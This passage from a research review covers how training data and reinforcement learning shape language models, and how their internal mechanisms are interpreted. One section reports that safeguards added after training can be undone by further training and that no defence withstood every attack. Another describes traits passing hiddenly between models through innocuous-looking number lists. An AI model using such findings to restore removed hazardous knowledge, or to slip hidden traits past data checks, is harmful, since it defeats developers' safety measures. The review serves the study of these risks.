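The evidence from adding translations is also mixed. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four English-Finnish models on text containing 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% translated pairs. By the end of training, the representations of the two languages overlapped similarly in all four models. However, the 0% model may still have seen some translations, because the researchers added no pairs but started from web text. *Copy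 First, Translate Later* (2026) reports small amounts of accidental translation in its model's training data, although none was included deliberately.

When training text in a language is scarce, adding translated text seems to improve more than a model's ability to translate. *MuBench* (2025) reports that when 90% of the training text was English, a small amount of translated text brought a model's Chinese up to the level of one trained on 250 billion Chinese tokens. The order of training may also matter. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) reports that a first stage that used the pairing between translated documents, followed by ordinary training, led to better translation and general understanding than ordinary training alone.

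### Keeping dangerous biology out

Researchers remove biology papers from training data to find out whether they can keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject without making it worse at everything else. Their aim is practical, since it is unsurprising that a model trained on such papers can answer questions about biology.

Developers usually add safeguards after training, by teaching a model to refuse certain requests or trying to suppress what it knows. The knowledge often remains latent, and further training can bring it back. This is a particular worry with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep models from acquiring the knowledge.

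The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights and used an ordinary test of biological knowledge as a proxy for dangerous ability. Its questions concern subjects related to biological weapons but are harmless in themselves. The researchers listed 6,178 technical terms and discarded every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a less strict version, a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those trained on filtered data repeated a little text to reach that total.

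The test needed work too. Simply choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original, with four options per question. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. One dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other had the model rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. Guessing gives 25% on both:

| Filtering in both stages | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average on four general tests |
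|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Blocklist only | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35% | 26% | 57% |

Filtering reduced the score to chance when the model rated answers separately, but not on multiple choice. The filtered models may have kept some knowledge, or they may have picked up on remaining hints in the options. A failed attempt to make the models even less knowledgeable makes the second explanation more plausible. O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on biology documents that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be false, and the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biology in general, which helped them exploit the hints.

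Filtering did not noticeably reduce general ability. The filtered models differed from one another about as much as from the unfiltered one, so small differences in the last column mean little.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on papers about the excluded subjects. The models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterward could resist. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either. These results are good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, since a model in which it was only suppressed should have recovered it quickly. The researchers point out, though, that 10,000 steps is not a lot of training for someone determined.

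The filtered models did well on 1,000 new questions that the researchers wrote from summaries of biology papers, provided the relevant summary was in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to answer questions about a passage. Whether such a model is "capable" in this area therefore depends on whether we count prompts that contain the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes the subject made it worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

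Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge from many kinds of text.

### Filtering a few words at a time

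A blocklist that discards whole documents loses a lot of harmless text. For instance, an article about growing vegetables in water might mention that the method reduces the risk of salmonella. A document filter has to either keep that medical remark or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology.

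A small trained classifier used context to label each token as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but training did not reward the model for predicting them. A stricter version also replaced them with a placeholder. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, both versions did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

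They repeated this with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained under the stricter version. For document filtering, the ratio was about one thirtieth. Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so even modest differences in loss produce large ratios. But the largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and did not do noticeably worse on subjects outside biology and medicine.

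Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, whereas removing translated pairs had less effect on Briakou and colleagues' larger model. The two studies used different measures, but the subject matter may also explain the contrast. A larger model can learn much about translation from separate texts in two languages, but it can't work out the correct dose of a drug in a similarly indirect way. Rathi and Radford warn that their trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

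### Side effects of removal

A model retrained without some text may also learn different things from the text that remains. Borkar and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) that removing some people's personal information from the training data can lead a model to memorise other people's. Comparing models trained with and without a set of documents therefore measures the whole effect of removing them, including any changes in what the model learns from the rest of the data.

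A more basic problem is that filters select text by its subject, but text can also teach a model things unrelated to that subject. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the original model, trained on those lists, also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect did not occur when the two models had different starting weights.

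This is unlikely to have affected the translation experiments much, since it requires text written by a closely related model. But it matters for developers who train new models on the output of older ones, because they could check every word of that output and find nothing to remove.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Ideally, researchers would measure what each document contributes to a model by retraining without it, but this is infeasible for billions of documents. They instead try to estimate each document's contribution from a model they have already trained. Barez and colleagues survey these methods, which they call training-data attribution. Some look for word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text, while others use gradients to estimate a document's influence.

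Let $f$ be something one wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular translation. The usual estimate asks how $f$ would change if a document $z$ counted slightly more in training:

$$\Delta f \approx -\epsilon\, \nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_z(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the trained weights, $L_z$ is the loss on the document, and $\epsilon$ is the small extra weight the document receives. A small negative $\epsilon$ represents removing the document. The matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around $\theta$, and researchers have to approximate it for a large network. Roughly, a document has a large positive influence if lowering the loss on it would also raise $f$.

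The formula is reliable only for small changes near the final weights, and removing a whole subject from the training text is a large one. Suppose a model needs about a thousand translated pages to learn to translate, and its training text contains a hundred thousand. Removing any one page makes almost no difference, so each has an estimated influence close to zero, and the total for all hundred thousand may also be close to zero. Yet a model retrained without any of them couldn't translate. An experimenter who ablates two redundant attention heads one at a time misses their effect for the same reason.

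Influence estimates are still useful for deciding what to remove in a retraining experiment. Rathi and Radford suggest using them to choose which tokens to filter, because some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing any medical knowledge. A classifier for medical content would miss that text.

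## Reasoning improved by reinforcement learning

The translation and biology experiments changed the text that a model learned from, but reinforcement learning can improve a model without any new text from outside, because the model learns from its own answers. In a well-known demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it further on mathematics, coding and logic problems. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning before the answer. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it went back over its own steps more often, sometimes after writing "wait".

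At this stage the model received no worked solutions and no feedback on which of its steps were wrong. The reward depended on the last line of an answer that could run to thousands of words. How could such a crude signal improve the steps leading to that line?

### Learning from the last line

The training repeats a short loop:

1. Give the model a problem and sample several answers. The model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
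2. Check each final answer against the known one. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. For coding problems, run the program on test cases instead.
3. Work out how far each reward is above or below the average for that problem.
4. Change the weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more probable and those in below-average answers less probable.

DeepSeek used a version called GRPO, which calculates step 3 as

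$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per problem. If 4 of them are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Every token in a right answer gets the same credit, including tokens in mistaken steps. But DeepSeek's run used about 5.3 million answers, and across that many, useful steps occur more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so training can reinforce them without a reward that identifies them.

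The formula also implies that a model must sometimes solve a problem before training can make it solve that problem often. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the average reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is under 0.2%. This requirement is specific to this training recipe, since a trainer could give partial credit or start with worked examples.

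### Checking and backtracking

Occasional success isn't enough to predict how much a model will improve. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

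Before training, Qwen's answers already showed four habits more often than Llama's: checking results, backtracking from failed attempts, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. To test whether these habits explained Qwen's better results after training, the researchers primed Llama with a small set of Countdown answers, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to display the habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The primed Llama did about as well as Qwen.

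Two control experiments make this more convincing. When the priming examples contained empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not help. When the examples showed the habits but all reached wrong answers, Llama improved as much as it had with correct examples. Apparently it needed to learn how to search, and the rewards could then favour the searches that succeeded. When the examples had contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

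Claude's examples were all about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried ordinary mathematical web pages. They made two collections of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four habits and the other with almost none. After training on the first collection, Llama improved about as much as Qwen, but it improved only a little after training on the second. A larger Qwen model had rewritten both collections in the same format, so imitating Qwen's general style can't explain the difference.

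Gandhi and colleagues say that models need such habits to make good use of longer answers. Their experiments support the narrower claim that the habits were a non-redundant part of the training recipe for small models learning Countdown. The game is mostly trial and error, so a player who never abandons a bad attempt will do badly. The researchers expect other tasks to depend on other habits.

### Rewards by coin toss

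In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewards must go to the right answers to improve reasoning, by replacing the usual reward with worse ones. (This is a different group from the Shao and colleagues who studied bilingual documents.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. It scored 49.4% before this training.

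| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Anything, on the toss of a coin | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers may work because many of those answers are nearly right, so much of the reasoning behind them is sound. Rewards assigned by coin toss are more puzzling because they carry no information about the problem.

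Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's habit of writing Python code, which it had no way to run, and then predicting the output. Before reinforcement learning, the model did this in 65% of its answers. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers containing code to more than 90%. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect without any training, raising the score to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

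Shao and colleagues attribute the tendency of rewards assigned by coin toss to favour code to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers, and clipping limits how far they can move a token's probability, for example to 20% in either direction. Once the probability passes a limit, GRPO ignores rewards that would move it further away but still acts on those that would bring it back.

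*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with two tokens. One has a probability of 0.5, so its limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping limits its movement in both directions. The other has a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping can only raise it. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even likelier, and a model that usually writes code, for example, will write it more often.

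When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though some runs still improved by chance.

### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues proposed another explanation, that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems.

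This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems had leaked into Qwen's training text. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset. Random rewards might then have helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

To remove the leak, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten operations. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers soon ruined its performance. So correct rewards are necessary for some kinds of improvement.

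However, unlike the MATH-500 problems, the new ones are long sums, which leave little room for switching to a better strategy. The result therefore doesn't show whether leaked answers or the Python habit explains the gains on MATH-500. AIME 2025 is a better comparison because its problems come from a real competition held after the models' training text was collected. On AIME 2025, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards raised Qwen's score clearly more than the other rewards, which changed it by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

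This is evidence for the leak, but memorised answers can't explain everything. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. When they reworded a problem as a different story, the model stopped using code. Perhaps it had memorised methods for familiar-looking problems as well as some of the answers.

Part of the gain also came from prompting. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's standard chat format greatly lowered the untrained model's score, and that training mostly restored it to what it would have been without that format. Shao and colleagues sometimes got a high score from the untrained model by adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt. To that extent, the untrained model already had the ability, but the usual prompt hid it.

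### When every study uses the same models

Researchers usually chose Qwen models for this work because anyone could download them and they were good at mathematics. Shao and colleagues tested two published training methods that worked on Qwen on other model families. One method rewards the model's most common answer, and the other trains on a single problem. With few exceptions, neither helped Llama or OLMo2, whose training data is also public. Someone who had tested only Qwen could have concluded that correct rewards hardly matter for any model.

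The same narrowness can make a condition look necessary when it isn't. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy and the use of Python rose together under random and wrong rewards. Researchers who studied only this model might reasonably have thought that improvement depended on writing more code. But in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, answers with code were right 39.9% of the time and answers in plain language 61.5%, and about 94% of the model's average improvement came from problems where it stopped using code. Training moved each model towards the method that already worked better for it.

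*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that a version of OLMo-2 improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards. Llama and OLMo2 had earlier gained little or got worse with such rewards, so learning from them seemed to require peculiarities of Qwen. In the new experiment, the researchers assigned rewards by coin toss on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was sharply different when they left out the instruction. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

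A large gain therefore requires neither a Qwen model nor a correct reward, and in this case the training prompts contained no real questions. The model does need some ability that the training can bring out. Researchers still disagree about how this happens. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists the clipping effect, leaked tests and the general strength of the model as competing explanations. It describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including random rewards as a control.

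### One success in many attempts

If coin tosses can bring out an ability that was already there, perhaps correct rewards do the same, only better. To test this, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The untrained model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

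| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 55% | nearly 100% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt, and worse if it gets many.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested it on problems that it had not trained on:

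| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The base model solved the same 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, and can leave it unable to find others. Training a model on worked answers from a stronger one raised pass@k at every value of k tested, apparently because those answers contained methods the weaker model lacked.

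With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the untrained model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24. But even an example they print as correct gets the right answer partly by luck. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel because it needs only the difference between the two totals. The method is sound, but a model that makes such mistakes can't use it reliably.

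Treating pass@256 as the limit of what a model can do is also problematic. A language model gives every token some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. Yue and colleagues accept this and answer that a few hundred attempts are a practical limit. But if having a capability means succeeding reliably, a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts doesn't have it, and reinforcement learning can create the capability without making any new problem solvable within 256 attempts.

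### New problems from old steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can also extend what a model can solve, by improving simple steps until the model can combine them in longer solutions. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the long one 12% of the time, even though training has only made familiar steps more reliable.

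The paper cites experiments on Countdown and other artificial tasks in which pass@k rose substantially after training. Wu and colleagues found similar evidence with arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better in one attempt than it had in the best of 16 before training. They attribute this to its skill at single operations carrying over to longer calculations. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct didn't surpass its own best of 16 from before training, so this kind of extension also depends on the starting model.

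Yue and colleagues' run may have been too short to show such an effect. It lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's, and they leave open whether much more training would change the result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a short run mainly taught a model to format its answers. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when formatting was ignored, so longer training did improve its reasoning. However, on 29 problems that the model got right only after reinforcement learning in the original comparison, the model without that training could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

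Other evidence from late 2026 also points mostly to reliability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the untrained model finishes eight attempts at a problem and gets them all wrong. This test is lenient because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail eight times in a row in 43% of cases. Even so, the paper's subtitle summarizes the gains as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach". "Finishing" means completing an answer within the permitted length, which can raise a score without improving reasoning.

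*What Broke & Why* (2026) treats the debate as settled, stating that "RL sharpens. It does not expand." Its evidence is a 200-step run on Qwen3-14B, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that fall would be one problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) more cautiously calls the debate unresolved.

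Yue and colleagues seem to be right that short training on competition problems mostly improves reliability. Training might still enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, if they are built from many steps that it can practise separately. Most of the models Yue and colleagues used were versions of Qwen, and only one of those tested on mathematics was a Llama model, so how far their result extends to other model families is less certain than one might expect from the number of experiments.

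## Why mechanisms in trained networks are hard to state

The experiments on translation and reasoning showed what those abilities depended on in training, but none of them described the parts of a network that translate or reason. The first difficulty is deciding what the parts are, even though researchers can read every weight and repeat any run exactly. Even for small networks that do modular addition, researchers disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are one method or two.

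### Three features in two dimensions

The obvious parts of a network are its neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons. They can do so if each feature has its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron values, and the directions overlap. The paper's term for this is superposition.

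Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two internal values and recover them later. It can use three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\ 0) \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The network stores several features at once by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by multiplying each stored value by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the results, and setting the sum to zero if it is negative.

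| Features present | Stored values | Readings for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features A, B and C is present, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Neither of the two stored values corresponds to a single feature. The first, for example, increases with A and decreases with B or C.

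Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If the three features occur independently and each is present 5% of the time, only about 5% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57%. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained tiny networks to store five features in two values. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. It stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Networks that could not set negative readings to zero never stored more features than they had dimensions.

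A large network has room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of their toy result carries over to real networks. They knew which features their networks had to store because they had generated the data themselves. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, or even an agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues had in mind a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular.

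### Sparse autoencoders and their seeds

If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the internal values of the first. It turns a list of internal values $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

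Training makes the rebuilt $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. In the triangle example, three entries with directions along A, B and C would meet both aims well, because most inputs would then need only one active entry.

Sparse autoencoders don't learn the same features every time, which makes the method less convincing. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. They matched features between the two autoencoders and counted a feature as shared if its direction was similar enough to its match's. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were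 shared. They also trained nine autoencoders on a much smaller model, and about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Some of the features that failed to reappear had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. So a clear description doesn't show that a feature is one of the network's own units. Other researchers have obtained plausible descriptions from autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the internal values rather than a list of what the model uses.

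Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply so far in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with about 16,000 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The higher rate probably reflects the smaller model and dictionary, and a slightly looser test of similarity. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them did much less harm to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often.

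The unstable features also covered much the same region of the space in every run. Two autoencoders may cover the same region but divide it into different features, just as distances north and east can describe any position on a map, and so can distances north-east and north-west. But the region was large, which makes the overlap weaker evidence that the runs agree. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

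### Training with mostly zero weights

Another reply is to train networks that are easier to analyse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the network to the parts needed for each of several simple tasks. The remaining circuits were small enough to read, and their neurons often matched recognisable concepts. Barez and colleagues class this approach as interpretability by design.

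For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits clearer but its predictions worse. Larger networks allow a better trade-off, but the OpenAI researchers found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards. Superposition may explain why predictions get worse. Overlapping directions let a network represent more features than it has neurons, and a network whose neurons have few connections has less scope to use such overlap.

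A readable circuit in such a network is also only a candidate explanation of how an ordinary network does the same task. Turning it into an actual explanation would require connecting the two kinds of network, and the OpenAI researchers reported early attempts to do so.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Even when the units are settled, there may be many descriptions of what they do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

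When each circuit was run without the rest of the network, 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total, where an interpretation assigns logic gates to the circuit's units.

It's easy to see where the interpretations come from. Suppose a unit simply adds the two inputs:

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
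|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The unit can be interpreted as computing OR if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", or as computing AND if the threshold is 1.5. Both interpretations pass if the later units can be interpreted to match.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could carry it out. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 placements that passed all their tests, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments, they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, with no network having exactly one.

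Some of these explanations don't compete. Several of the 85 circuits may be at work in the network at once, and a full account would then include them all. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers shouldn't expect one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and different divisions of a network may suit different purposes. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the level of description fixed, so an account in which a unit computes AND does compete with one in which the same unit computes OR.

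A better reply is that XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out explanations. Training networks to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. The problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

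### When the mapping does the work

To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, one has to say which internal values correspond to which of the algorithm's variables. Researchers test such a mapping by swapping:

1. Run the network on two inputs and record its internal values for both.
2. Apply the mapping, which rewrites each set of values so that one block of numbers is supposed to hold the variable.
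3. Copy that block from the second run into the first, undo the mapping and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the network's answer is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap.

If the mapping doesn't change the values, this is ordinary activation patching. Researchers usually allow only slightly more general mappings, such as rotations, because they expect features to be directions. The general definition doesn't require this restriction.

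Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a limit on how complicated the mapping can be, some mapping will pass every swap for any network and any algorithm that both solve a task. This makes the test nearly worthless without such a limit. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every answer, and that the network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, a complicated enough mapping can recover the whole input from the internal values, compute the algorithm's output, and choose new values that make the network produce the same output.

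They showed that such mappings are easy to find in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded which of the two people was giving. With a flexible mapping, Pythia models passed essentially every swap, even when their weights were random and they could not do the task. With a rotation, the score roughly followed the model's ability at the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

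Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this problem to older triviality arguments in philosophy about what it takes for a physical system to run a program. If we can freely choose which physical states stand for which steps, even a rock seems to run almost any program. Geiger and colleagues think we should decide which mappings to allow by whether they help with prediction and generalisation.

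In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the flexible mapping did badly when tested on names it hadn't been trained on. It had apparently learned about particular names rather than a variable that the network uses for any name. So a mapping should be required to work on new material, and an untrained network is a useful control. Neither check is foolproof. Even the rotation, a less flexible mapping, sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may also have learned part of the task.

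*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this may not establish where in the network each variable is.

### Stricter standards for an explanation

One response is to set a stricter standard for explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's intermediate values.

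The toy network that picks the larger of two numbers shows the difference. The versions that start from $a$ and from $b$ give the same outputs, but for the inputs 3 and 7, the first has intermediate values 3 and 4, and the second has 7 and 0. Only one of them can be explanatorily faithful to a given network. But in a large network, researchers still have to choose how to match the steps to the internal values, and Sutter and colleagues' result applies to that choice.

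In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. One must be able to reconstruct what each part does from its description, to within a chosen tolerance. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. These criteria would rule out both readings of the XOR unit above. Someone who knows only that the unit computes OR can't tell whether its value is 1 or 2, and the best guess of 1.5 is off by 0.5. "Adds the two inputs" is just as short and reconstructs every value.

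Many of the 45,000 interpretations therefore probably survive only because the original test discards information in the network. The stricter standard still doesn't guarantee a single best interpretation, because what counts as short depends on what the reader already knows, as Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't help if the mechanism has no short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the whole enterprise depends on a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn.

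### Heads that take over

Redundancy makes a mechanism hard to state even when researchers have a good account of its main parts. The best-known case is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. The average lead is 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

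Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked backwards, patching one path at a time to see which heads affected it. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The main ones do three jobs:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Induction heads help with this, though here they pass on a position instead of predicting the next token.
2. Other heads use this to reduce the attention that the last position pays to "John".
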